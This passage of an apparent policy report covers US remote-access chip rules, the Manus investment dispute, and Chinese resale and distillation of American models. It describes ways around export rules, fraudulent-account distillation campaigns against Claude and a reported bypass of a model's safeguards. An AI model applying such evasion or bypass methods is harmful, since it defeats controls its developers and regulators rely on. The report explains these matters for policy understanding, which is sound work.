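BIS required a license to move or use hardware, which it clearly regulates, rather than to rent it out. For new sales, this is a fairly small legal step beyond its existing end-use controls.

BIS's position is weaker when the chips stay where they are. An operator that replaces a Japanese tenant with a Chinese one could argue that its use of the chips hasn't changed, because it is still renting them out. According to WilmerHale, BIS appears to be claiming authority over a service that foreign companies provide, contrary to the agency's own 2009 advice. The 90-day deadline is the most doubtful part, since it applies even if an operator doesn't buy or change anything. WilmerHale notes that BIS did not identify which existing prohibition a license would lift in that case.

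Fedasiuk said that the Commerce Department considered regulating computing services in the mid-2000s, but that its lawyers concluded it lacked the authority. In August 2026, Tom's Hardware cited a Baker McKenzie lawyer who considered this "widely acknowledged".

BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would explicitly add remote access to the activities that BIS can license and punish, alongside exports, reexports and transfers. The House passed a version in 2024 and another on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The Senate has not passed it. BIS's support for the bill would be useful evidence for anyone challenging the rule, but it doesn't settle whether BIS already has the power, because agencies sometimes ask Congress to confirm powers they think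 they already have.

Congress may still provide the authority through the remote access provisions of the AI Overwatch Act. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Senator Dave McCormick, a sponsor of the Senate's Remote Access Security Act, backs these provisions.

More contentiously, BIS now says that the 2023 headquarters test "is not, and has never been" limited to chips delivered to Chinese companies. In its view, the words "for an entity" also cover chips bought on a Chinese company's behalf and data centers where a Chinese company is the main remote user. Under this reading, Megaspeed's 2024 agreement with Alibaba might have required a license if Alibaba was to use most of a data center. BIS advises companies that violated the test to report themselves.

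The wording supports part of that reading. An operator that buys racks only after finding a Chinese tenant, as INF Tech's operator did, has arguably bought them for that tenant. The 50 percent test is harder to defend, because BIS did not put it in the 2023 rule and in 2025 still described rentals for model training as a red flag, not a violation. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier deployments "contestable", and a company facing a penalty could reasonably argue that it had no fair warning.

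A court may not decide these questions soon. The export control statute exempts BIS from most of the usual judicial review, and a data center operator that sued would be suing the agency that licenses its future chips. Companies are therefore likely to comply even where they doubt the legal basis.

### Ways around the rule

Chips in a Virginia data center have not been exported, so the rule doesn't stop a Chinese company from renting them. ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this, but asks whether Chinese AI companies will start renting in Virginia in the meantime. US investigators can get records from a Virginia operator much more easily than from one in Johor, which would help them notice a large Chinese tenant but not stop a lawful rental. The provisions in the defense bill may not stop such rentals either, since Eastland describes them as covering data centers overseas.

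A Chinese company could also hide behind a local tenant. BIS says it included indirect ownership and control to prevent evasion through restructurings and spinoffs. But in Southeast Asia a data center operator is often a landlord that provides the building, electricity and cooling for other companies' servers. Royce Tan, an analyst at Malaysia's MBSB Research, says such landlords may have little idea who ends up using the chips, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). The license requirement for the five countries should help, because BIS can question a buyer before the chips arrive. The rule does much less in countries where only the data center control applies.

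On November 30, Nvidia said it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use its location software, which had been optional. This should help against smuggling, but not against customers who hide their identity when renting chips.

A company could rent from several operators and stay below the threshold at each. Ten unconnected data centers could each rent it four GB200 racks:

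10 × 10,368,000 = 103,680,000 TPP

That equals about 6,500 H100s, and none of the ten operators would need a license under the 12 million TPP test. But training the most advanced models usually takes thousands of chips that exchange data constantly over very fast connections, so ten small clusters in different cities would be a poor substitute for one large one. They would be much more useful for smaller experiments or for serving finished models to users, where each cluster can work alone. If the company connected the sites to pool their work, they might count as linked data centers, but only if each operator knew about the others.

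Chinese companies can also turn to Chinese chips. US rules cover many of these too, because foreign factories made them with American technology, and in 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere risked violating its regulations. That warning might deter a Malaysian data center, but it has little force inside China. *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* (Pak, 2026) reports that Chinese AI developers still tell Paul Triolo, a technology policy expert at the consultancy Albright Stonebridge, that they prefer Nvidia's chips. Chinese chipmakers can't meet demand for now, though Triolo thinks that could start to change in 2027.

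The biggest uncertainty is how BIS will use its discretion, because it could approve most applications or almost none under the same rule. BIS (2026) itself credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule. ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce it strictly, especially after President Trump pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang, who had resigned during the Megaspeed scandal. Fedasiuk also thinks the rule's effect depends entirely on enforcement.

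### Malaysia and its neighbors

Natixis estimates that 32 percent of the data center capacity operating in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has links to China, based on known owners and tenants. If every unidentified tenant were Chinese, the share would be 63 percent. Malaysia and Thailand have the highest shares, at more than 45 percent each, while Singapore's is about 15 percent. These figures cover all data centers, not only those with advanced AI chips, so they don't show how much business needs a license.

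Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said his ministry also had no details yet about operators' customers in China. The ministry plans to make data centers declare their US-controlled chips, but the government doesn't expect to present a broader data center law to parliament until 2027. Operators will probably have to meet the American deadline in February before that law exists.

The Malaysian bank CIMB estimates that the restrictions could reduce Malaysia's economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points in the worst case, in which data centers suffer six months of disruption and developers postpone a quarter of the capacity under construction. The economy grew 5.5 percent in the third quarter of 2026, so even this outcome would be mild for the country as a whole. Data centers import much of their most expensive equipment, which limits how much of the spending adds to Malaysian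 output. The damage would be more serious in Johor, where one property consultant described "a sudden chill amid a boom" but said investors had become more selective and had not left (The Straits Times, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, 2026).

Second finance minister Amir Hamzah Azizan played down the risk, telling Bloomberg that Western companies dominate Malaysia's large cloud business and mostly use the capacity themselves. But The Business Times' *‘Chilling effect’* cites figures from DBS, a Singapore bank, that show US-based companies account for only about 30 percent of the power that data centers have contracted for in Malaysia. DBS says the other users are "less clear".

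Banks reacted within days. Maybank, Malaysia's largest, is reviewing its data center clients, and Citigroup and Standard Chartered are asking borrowers who uses their chips, according to The Business Times' *Maybank reviews portfolio as chip curbs hit data centres*. Developers have raised $48 billion in syndicated loans for Southeast Asian data centers since 2023. According to one cost model that Natixis cites, an operator that buys a B200 cluster mostly with debt must rent it out about 80 percent of the time to cover its monthly costs. If a Chinese tenant with a quarter of the chips left, the operator would lose money until it found another tenant. Lenders have already frozen one $480 million loan for Nvidia hardware.

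American cloud companies should gain because their exemption lets them keep building while local operators wait for licenses. Analysts at Kenanga, a Malaysian investment bank, expect demand to shift toward the American companies. Malaysian construction firms may be little affected, because their main data center clients are companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026). In Singapore, the American operator Digital Realty says it may favor tenants that can import chips more easily. An analyst at Macquarie Capital expects "a slowdown, not a halt" in the region.

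The effects could spread beyond the five countries because the data center control applies worldwide. Natixis points to deals under review in Japan and to ByteDance's data centers in Finland.

### Beijing's response

China's Foreign Ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. The Commerce Ministry accused Washington of interfering in normal trade between Chinese and foreign companies, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*. By early December, Beijing had not announced any of the countermeasures it had threatened.

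Beijing may be less unhappy with the rule than it says. Haishi Li, an economist at the University of Hong Kong, told Pak that the rule would raise costs and slow innovation at Chinese AI companies but was "great news" for Chinese chipmakers, which now have the whole domestic market. The government's five-year plan also favors homegrown technology. Despite Beijing's encouragement to use domestic chips, a company such as ByteDance would probably have kept renting Nvidia chips in Johor for as long as it could. The American rule pushes it toward Chinese suppliers.

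## Manus and the screening of investments

Data center operators now have to find out whether their customers are Chinese, and Manus shows how hard that can be to decide. Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as research or building a website with little supervision. Its founders developed it in China, took money from an American venture capital firm, moved to Singapore and sold the business to Meta. The US Treasury questioned the investment, but the Chinese government undid the sale.

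### From Beijing to Singapore, and to Meta

According to a legal analysis from Chambers, a guide to law firms, Xiao Hong's company Beijing Butterfly Effect was founded in April 2022, and its engineers developed an early version of Manus. A sister company in Singapore followed in about 2023. Manus was released by invitation only on March 6, 2025. In April and May, Manus raised $75 million in a round led by Benchmark, a Silicon Valley firm, and a Benchmark partner joined the board. The company was valued at about $500 million, according to press reports.

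The Treasury Department soon asked Benchmark whether new US limits on investing in Chinese technology covered the deal, as Semafor's *US Treasury examining Benchmark Capital’s ties to Chinese startup Manus AI* (2025) reported on May 9. Benchmark's lawyers had advised that the limits did not cover it. Treasury has not publicly announced a conclusion.

In mid-2025 Manus moved its headquarters and most of its Chinese staff to Singapore. By December it had annualized revenue of more than $100 million and, by its own count, 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco. Thubron writes in *China blocks Meta's $2 billion Manus deal over national security concerns* that Manus's parent company still had engineers in Beijing and Wuhan, so the move may have been less complete than the employee count suggests.

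Manus announced on December 29, 2025, that it was joining Meta. Press reports put the purchase price at $2 billion to $2.5 billion. China's Commerce Ministry said on January 8 that it would assess whether the sale complied with Chinese law, according to Caixin's *China to Review Meta’s Acquisition of AI Startup Manus* (2026). In March the authorities barred Xiao and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, from leaving China. On April 27 China's main planning agency ordered the parties to cancel the deal, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* (2026). The law firm O’Melveny says this was the first time China had used its security review of foreign investment to unwind a completed deal.

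The founders and three earlier investors, Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund, bought the company back from Meta at a valuation of $2 billion. In June, Manus had considered becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026), but it isn't publicly known whether it did. It resumed independent operations on September 1, according to Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*. Later that month it was close to raising $500 million at a valuation of $4 billion, according to The Business Times' *Manus eyes US$4 billion value in first round since Meta breakup*.

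### What the US rule covers

The rules that Treasury asked Benchmark about took effect on January 2, 2025. They ban some American investments in Chinese companies that work on AI, advanced chips or quantum computing, and require investors to report others within 30 days after the deal closes. Investors don't have to wait for permission to make the deals they report.

The rule applies to American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, to companies organized in the United States, and to anyone in the country. It covers purchases of shares, loans that can be converted into shares, joint ventures, and new operations in China, among other things. It exempts most purchases of publicly traded shares, so an American mutual fund can still buy Alibaba stock.

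Several provisions deal with money that goes through a third country:

- American investors must report, or take all reasonable steps to prevent, covered investments by foreign companies they control.
- An American who works for a foreign fund may not knowingly direct it into a deal that would be illegal for an American investor.
- An American pension fund that puts money into a Singapore venture fund is covered if it knows the fund will probably invest in covered Chinese companies, though there are exceptions for small stakes and for funds that promise not to use the money that way.

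For AI, the treatment of a deal depends on what the Chinese company develops:

| AI system | Investment |
|---|---|
| Intended for military use, government intelligence or mass surveillance | Banned |
| Trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Banned |
| Trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, mainly on biological sequence data | Banned |
| Trained with more than 10²³ operations | Must be reported |
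| Intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics or the control of robots | Must be reported |

About 100 Nvidia H100s could perform 10²³ operations in a month if they ran at 40 percent of their advertised speed. Reaching 10²⁵ in the same time would take about 10,000 chips.

An investor who doesn't look into these questions can still be liable. Under US Treasury regulations, the department can treat an investor as having had reason to know whatever a "reasonable and diligent inquiry" would have found.

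### Did Manus count as Chinese?

A company incorporated outside China can count as Chinese in any of three main ways:

- Its headquarters or principal place of business is in China, Hong Kong or Macau. US Treasury's *Principal place of business* (2024) defines the latter as the main place from which managers direct the company.
- Chinese citizens, companies or government bodies together hold at least half of its shares, its votes or the votes on its board. Under US Treasury's *Person of a country of concern*, Chinese citizens who have US citizenship or permanent residence don't count.
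- It has a stake in, or power over, a Chinese company in one of the covered fields, and more than half of its revenue, profit, investment or operating costs come from such companies.

The ownership test resembles the one in the suspended affiliates rule, but it counts stakes held by ordinary Chinese citizens as well as by companies on a US list. If Chinese founders own 35 percent of a startup in Singapore and a Beijing venture fund owns 20 percent, the startup counts as Chinese because their stakes total 55 percent, even if everyone who works there has left China. If a founder with 10 percent became a US permanent resident, the total would drop to 45 percent and the startup would no longer count as Chinese under this test.

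Benchmark's lawyers argued that Manus was not really based in China because its parent company was incorporated in the Cayman Islands and its staff worked in several countries. That doesn't settle the matter, since a Cayman company run from Beijing counts as Chinese. The tests would probably have come out as follows:

| Test | Benchmark's investment, spring 2025 | Meta's purchase, December 2025 |
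|---|---|---|
| Managed from China | Probably yes | Probably no |
| At least half Chinese-owned | Unknown | Unknown |
| More than half of its finances tied to Chinese companies | Possibly | Probably no |

The parent company's ownership isn't public. Xiao held 28 percent of the Beijing company in early 2025, but that is a separate legal entity.

### Was Manus developing AI?

The lawyers' stronger argument was that Manus was a "wrapper", a product built on other companies' models, and therefore did not develop AI in the rule's sense. It used Anthropic's Claude and models from Alibaba, and only fine-tuned some of them, which means giving a finished model a little extra training for particular tasks. Fine-tuning normally takes far fewer than 10²³ operations.

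But the rule's definition of an AI system includes software that runs on a model, so a wrapper can qualify. The harder question is whether the original training of a borrowed model counts toward the thresholds. A common estimate of the computing needed to train a model is:

operations = 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, a model that developers could download at the time, has about 72 billion parameters and learned from about 18 trillion tokens:

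6 × (72 × 10⁹) × (18 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.8 × 10²⁴

If Manus fine-tuned a model of that size and the original training counted, Benchmark would have had to report the investment but could still have made it. The current rule would have banned the deal only if it were read even more broadly, for example to count the training of the largest Claude models, which Manus used but did not build.

Representative Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican, nevertheless cited the investment in May 2025 in support of a bill for stricter rules that would cover more AI models, and said Manus was developing "militarized artificial intelligence", according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). Manus sold a general assistant for office work and programming, and any evidence Barr had of a military purpose isn't public.

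Meta's purchase raised fewer problems under US law. Even if Manus still counted as Chinese in December, Washington's rule has an exception for an American buyer that buys out all the Chinese owners. The rule is meant to keep American money and expertise from helping Chinese companies, and a full purchase by Meta would have ended Chinese ownership of a Chinese-founded company.

### How China claimed a Singapore company

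The Chinese authorities based their claim on where Manus came from. China's Foreign Investment Law covers investments that foreigners make in China "directly or indirectly". The order prohibited the foreign acquisition of the "Manus project" without naming the Singapore company. Chambers infers that officials saw the research in Beijing, the move and the sale as one continuous matter. The order gave no reasons, and the parties could not appeal it.

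It is therefore hard to know in advance how strong a company's ties to China must be before Beijing will act. The authorities could also apply pressure more directly, because Xiao and Ji were in China and could not leave. Even long after a company has moved its registration, Beijing may be able to put pressure on a founder who has family or colleagues in China.

Other Chinese companies have moved to Singapore to escape scrutiny from the US or Chinese government. Fortune (2026) cites TikTok, which set up its international headquarters there but still faced a US ban, and the clothing company Shein, which has not yet listed on any stock exchange. Moving can still help an AI company under US export law, because the headquarters test for chips does not depend on the founders' nationality. Until November 2026, a startup that had really moved to Singapore could buy Nvidia chips freely, even if American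 investors still had to treat it as Chinese.

### The 2025 law and Treasury's proposal

Until December 2025, the investment rule rested on an executive order that a president could revoke. The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act), part of the annual defense law of December 18, 2025, gave it a statutory basis. The law added supercomputing and hypersonic systems, such as missiles that fly at more than five times the speed of sound, to the technologies covered. It also extended the rule to Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro, according to Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025). Treasury must also set up a program to find deals that investors failed to report.

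None of this takes effect until Treasury writes new regulations, and the law firm Steptoe calculates that the deadline is March 13, 2027. Treasury issued its proposal on October 22, 2026, and is accepting comments until December 7. The 2025 rules apply in the meantime.

For AI, the proposal goes well beyond what the law required. It would ban American investment in a Chinese company that develops any "super intelligence system", the term that a recent executive order tells agencies to use for AI. Treasury would drop the training thresholds because models have improved greatly over the past two years for reasons other than more training, according to *Treasury Proposes Expansion of the Outbound Investment Program* (The National Law Review, 2026). That criticism of the old thresholds is fair, because much of what made Manus useful was how it directed existing models through a long task, which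 a count of training operations would not measure.

The ban would also cover companies that "enhance or extend" another company's model, for example by building an agent on top of it, according to Akin's *Treasury Proposes To Significantly Expand Prohibitions On US Outbound Investment* (2026). Benchmark's lawyers could no longer rely on the wrapper argument. They would also have more trouble arguing that Manus wasn't Chinese, since Treasury would consider where a company does its main work as well as where managers direct it. The same $75 million investment would almost certainly be illegal under the proposal.

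Simpler rules should save investors from estimating how much computing a startup has used. But they would also ban investment in many companies that have little to do with national security, such as a Shanghai firm selling an AI tool for accountants. The National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) notes that it is still unclear when using AI becomes developing it. Purely internal, noncommercial use of a finished model would be exempt.

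The proposal contains several other changes:

- Biotechnology would become a banned sector, including much of drug development.
- Deals that investors now only have to report would become illegal if the Chinese company is on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026). This would matter mainly for chips, because nearly all AI deals would be banned anyway.
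- The ban on investing in companies that make lithography machines would extend to DUV equipment.
- Investors could ask Treasury for nonbinding advice about a particular deal, but only after putting its main terms in a binding document.

Treasury has announced one penalty so far. In October 2026 it said it had fined Amidi, the parent of the startup investor Plug and Play, $200,000 because a Chinese fund that Amidi controlled had not reported a $92,478 investment in a Shanghai robotics company. Treasury did not say that the investment itself was illegal, according to The National Law Review's *Treasury Announces First Civil Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026). The current rule has no general minimum deal size, as The Legal 500's *Treasury’s First Outbound Investment Penalty* (2026) points out, though the proposal would exempt reportable deals of up to $50,000.

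The case shows that Treasury can find even a small deal inside China without a tip from the investor, but it isn't clear how many such deals it can pursue. Congress authorized up to $150 million for the program, but Treasury requested less than $10 million and seven new employees in its budget, according to Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026).

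### Foreign money in American AI companies

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government agencies led by Treasury, reviews investment coming into the United States. It can examine any deal that gives a foreign investor control of an American business. It can also examine smaller investments in companies that deal with critical technologies, important infrastructure or sensitive personal data, but only if the investor would get a board or observer seat, access to technical information that isn't public, or a say in important decisions.

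Investors must notify CFIUS in advance of some deals, for example if the company's technology would need a license for export to the investor's country. For other deals, notice is voluntary, but CFIUS can review an unreported deal years after it closed. It can demand changes, such as keeping the investor off the board or away from the company's technology. If it thinks no changes would be enough, it can ask the president to block the deal or order a sale.

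These powers matter for the Gulf because its state funds have become major investors in American AI. MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, has bought shares in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Two other Abu Dhabi funds, ADIA and Mubadala, still invest in China. A 2022 executive order directs CFIUS to consider an investor's ties to other countries, so CFIUS can object to a Gulf fund because of the fund's Chinese partners even if it has no concerns about the Gulf state.

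In 2023 Bloomberg reported that the US government had made Prosperity7, a venture fund owned by the Saudi oil company Aramco, sell its stake in Rain AI, a small American chip designer backed by OpenAI's Sam Altman. Prosperity7 also invested in Chinese startups. CFIUS keeps its cases confidential, so it isn't known whether Chinese ties were the reason for the sale or whether the committee has reviewed MGX's investments.

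A fund that buys a few percent of a large AI company, with no board seat and no access to its technology, generally falls outside CFIUS's powers. That makes sense if the worry is that secrets will leak, since a passive shareholder learns little. CFIUS is less useful against the influence an investor gains by funding a company. An AI developer that expects to need billions more from Abu Dhabi has a reason to support chip exports there, whatever the terms of its shareholder agreement. CFIUS also can't make a fund leave China altogether. G42 sold its Chinese holdings to get chips and investment from Microsoft, but a fund that wants only small American stakes faces much weaker pressure.

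The Trump administration has been trying to ease reviews for investors it trusts. Treasury announced on May 8, 2025, that it would set up a fast track for investors from allied and partner countries, according to the law firm Proskauer (2025). Investors would give CFIUS information about themselves before they proposed a particular deal, which should shorten later reviews. In February 2026, Treasury asked for public comments on the plan in its *Request for Information Pertaining to the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026).

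The policy behind the fast track offers quicker screening to investors that keep their distance from America's adversaries. A strict fast track would give Abu Dhabi's funds a reason to sell Chinese assets, as the chip licenses did for G42. If Treasury instead admits funds with large Chinese holdings because their governments have promised to invest in the United States, it will give up some of its best leverage over those funds.

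### Has American investment in Chinese AI fallen?

American venture capital investment in China fell from $32.9 billion in 2021 to $9.7 billion in 2022, according to PitchBook data that Reuters reported in August 2023, the month of the executive order. The drop came more than two years before the rule, so the rule can't have caused most of it. Beijing had cracked down on its own technology companies, China's economy was slowing, and venture investment was falling worldwide as interest rates rose.

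Political pressure may have had some effect even before the rule. In 2023, after years of criticism in Washington, the American venture firm Sequoia Capital announced that it would separate from its Chinese arm. That arm is now HSG, one of the investors that bought Manus back.

The best figures for AI and related fields come from Treasury, but they don't allow a clean comparison. It counted about 318 deals by 180 American investors in Chinese chips, AI and quantum technology from 2021 to 2023, or 106 a year. In the first 21 months of the rule it received about 100 reports, according to US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026):

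100 ÷ 21 × 12 ≈ 57 reports a year

The lower number doesn't show that investment halved, because the reports leave out deals that investors dropped because the rule banned them, deals too minor to fall under the rule, and deals, like the one with Manus, that investors decided they didn't have to report. Treasury also thought its earlier count was too low and tripled it when estimating the rule's costs. The figures show little more than that some American money still goes into these fields.

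The rule's effect will be even harder to isolate from 2026 on. In April, according to reports Thubron cites, Beijing told leading AI companies, including ByteDance and Moonshot, not to accept American money without approval. If American investment in Chinese AI now disappears, both governments' restrictions will have contributed.

### What screening can and can't stop

Money is the easiest part of an American investment to replace. Tencent took over Benchmark's stake in Manus and became the company's largest outside investor, while Benchmark made a profit of several times its investment. Treasury acknowledged in 2024 that investors from other countries might fill the gap, and said it was encouraging allies to adopt similar rules. The European Union has been considering its own. Even if every ally adopted such rules, Chinese state funds and companies such as Tencent could still finance the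 startups that Beijing cares about most.

Screening is more useful for limiting the help that investors provide along with their money. A partner at a leading Silicon Valley firm can introduce a startup to customers, recruit managers and advise it on selling abroad, and the firm's name reassures other investors. Tencent can't easily provide the same connections in the United States. Treasury designed its rule around these "intangible benefits", which is why a board seat can subject an otherwise exempt investment to it. CFIUS can similarly keep a foreign investor from seeing a company's unpublished technical information.

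Neither kind of screening can do much about knowledge that people already have. Engineers can change jobs, and anyone can read a published paper or download an open model. Meta and Manus worked together for about four months before China's order. They have stopped sharing data, but Meta's engineers still know what they learned during that time.

American investment in Manus arguably served American interests. The company moved its staff out of China after Benchmark invested, and by the end of 2025 its founders had agreed to work for Meta. In May 2025, when senators asked Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, about the investment, he said America's greatest advantage was attracting the world's best people and giving them venture capital. Under the proposed ban, founders like Xiao would probably have to leave China and find investors elsewhere before an American firm could help them.

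That argument weakened when Beijing undid the sale, because investors can no longer assume that a Chinese startup that moves to Singapore will be free to sell itself to an American company. But Beijing's order gives ambitious founders a reason to leave earlier, before they have built anything in China for the government to claim. The proposed US rule would make this harder for founders who remained Chinese citizens and owned most of their company, even if they had never employed anyone in China.

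## Reselling access to American models

While its engineers were still in China, Manus ran partly on Claude, a model that Anthropic doesn't sell there. American AI companies have mostly decided for themselves which countries to serve. Chinese developers have got around those restrictions by buying access through resellers and using false accounts, and some have used the models' answers to train competing models.

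### How a model differs from a chip

A chip can be in only one place, and a smuggler has to carry it there. A model's abilities are in its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. If a model has 72 billion weights and each takes up two bytes, the whole model takes up 144 gigabytes:

72 × 10⁹ × 2 bytes = 144 gigabytes

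That fits on a cheap portable drive, and a one-gigabit-per-second connection could send it abroad in about 20 minutes. The Bureau of Industry and Security warned in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that thieves could copy stolen weights and send them anywhere in the world instantly. The owner would still have its copy, so it might not notice the theft.

Most customers send requests over the internet to a model running in a data center, and they receive only its answers, not its weights. They often use an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests automatically. Unlike a chip seller, who can't take back a chip, the model's developer can close a customer's account at any time. But the developer may know little more about a customer than an internet address and a payment method, and a company in Shanghai can use a Singapore reseller's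 address and payment method.

A developer can also use the answers for distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This doesn't require the stronger model's weights, and the new model keeps what it learned after the account is closed.

### Who may use American models

OpenAI blocked access from China in July 2024. According to Tobin in *China fuelling AI goals with state backing, open source, infra funding*, Chinese programmers "shrugged" and turned to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. At the time, these were mostly Meta's models.

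Anthropic, citing national security, does not offer commercial access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Since September 2025 its terms have also excluded companies more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from countries it doesn't serve. This resembles the suspended affiliates rule, except that the owners don't have to be on a US government list. A Malaysian retailer 60 percent owned by a Chinese company could lawfully buy most American software, but Anthropic's terms would bar it from using Claude.

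These are contract terms, so a customer that breaks them can lose its account or be sued but has not necessarily broken export law. Osmonbekov (2026) noted in Fortune that US export controls didn't cover unauthorized distillation at scale. The companies can also change their terms when they like, and each has a commercial reason to be less strict than its competitors.

### The control on model weights

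The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 set chip quotas and created the first US export control on model weights. The control covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, unless the developer had published the weights. About 100,000 Nvidia H100s could perform that many operations in a month at 40 percent of their advertised speed.

Exporting such weights would have required a license for every country. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025) describes how BIS planned to treat different recipients and models:

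- Companies based in the United States or 18 close allies could use an exception if they stored the weights in a secure facility outside China, Macau and the other D:5 countries.
- BIS would presume denial for companies based anywhere else. OpenAI could probably not have given a copy of a covered model to G42 in Abu Dhabi, for example.
- The control extended to weights that a developer produced abroad on advanced chips subject to US law, which includes nearly all of Nvidia's.

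BIS exempted open-weight models from the control, along with closed models weaker than the best open one. The control would therefore have covered fewer models each time someone published a stronger open model. A Chinese company training in Malaysia could have escaped it by publishing its weights, as many Chinese developers do anyway. BIS also put no new limits on using models through apps and APIs, because it wanted customers around the world to keep using American AI. Resellers could therefore have sold that access even if the control had been fully enforced.

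The Trump administration dropped the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with its control on model weights. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) deleted the control and the version of the foreign direct product rule that supported it, according to Holland & Knight. BIS describes the deletion as formalizing its 2025 decision.

The deletion probably makes little difference to weights stored in the United States, because their owners have strong commercial reasons to protect them. It may matter more in the Gulf, where OpenAI would have to keep copies of its models' weights in Abu Dhabi to run them at Stargate UAE. The Diffusion Rule's published security standards no longer apply there, though the private terms of the UAE deal may include security requirements.

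### An export order for two models

The weight control was the only general rule of its kind, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department briefly restricted access to two models. On June 12 it ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreigner access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order applied to foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic couldn't exclude only foreigners at such short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

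The department acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Officials feared that users could get the model to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Two weeks later the department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5, and by July 1 it had lifted the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, among other things, according to a letter that DW described.

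The order's legal basis was new. The department treated the use of a model over the internet as an export, but Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 had taken the opposite view of cloud software. The department relied partly on a provision about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, yet the order covered every foreigner. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

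A narrower order could require licenses only for Chinese users. Anthropic already refuses to serve them but has difficulty finding the ones who hide their identity. A license requirement would add legal penalties but would not help Anthropic identify those users.

### Resellers and false accounts

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers. In a June letter to senators, reported by Euronext, it accused operators linked to Alibaba of using almost 25,000 more. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* adds that the operators concentrated on software engineering and on multi-step tasks that the model carries out by itself.

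| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million |
| Alibaba | More than 28.8 million, from April 22 to June 5, 2026 |

The Alibaba figures help explain why this traffic is hard to spot:

28.8 million exchanges ÷ 25,000 accounts ÷ 45 days ≈ 26 exchanges per account per day

A programmer could easily use Claude that often in a day. Some accounts were surely much busier than average, but many could have passed for ordinary customers. Anthropic says it found the February campaigns by comparing accounts, many of which were sending similar requests in a coordinated way.

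Many of the accounts belonged to commercial services that resell access to Claude and other American models. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced each account that Anthropic closed. It mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers, so a reseller's traffic can include requests from Chinese programmers who only want help with their code.

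OpenAI told the House China committee in February 2026 that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had used "obfuscated third-party routers" to hide where their requests came from, as quoted by The News. The memo suggests that distillation had continued despite OpenAI's efforts to block it, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Mahmood told the same committee in April that Google and xAI have made similar accusations against Chinese companies. Just Security reports that as early as 2024, Microsoft researchers had noticed people thought to be linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API.

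The American companies making these accusations compete with the companies they accuse, and they have not published the underlying records. But there is also evidence from China. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents and found that distilling American models had become common in industry, as reported in NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*. Chinese researchers had described some of this work openly in their papers. It is therefore well established that Chinese companies distill American models, but less certain how much each one did. Anthropic's own figures don't suggest that DeepSeek relied heavily on Claude, since MiniMax had more than 80 times as many exchanges with it as DeepSeek did.

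### The September 2026 advisory

On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* summarizes the accusations:

| Company | What the agencies allege |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Organized campaigns since late 2024 against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok |
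| Moonshot | Millions of exchanges with Claude and GPT from mid-2025, to improve its Kimi models |
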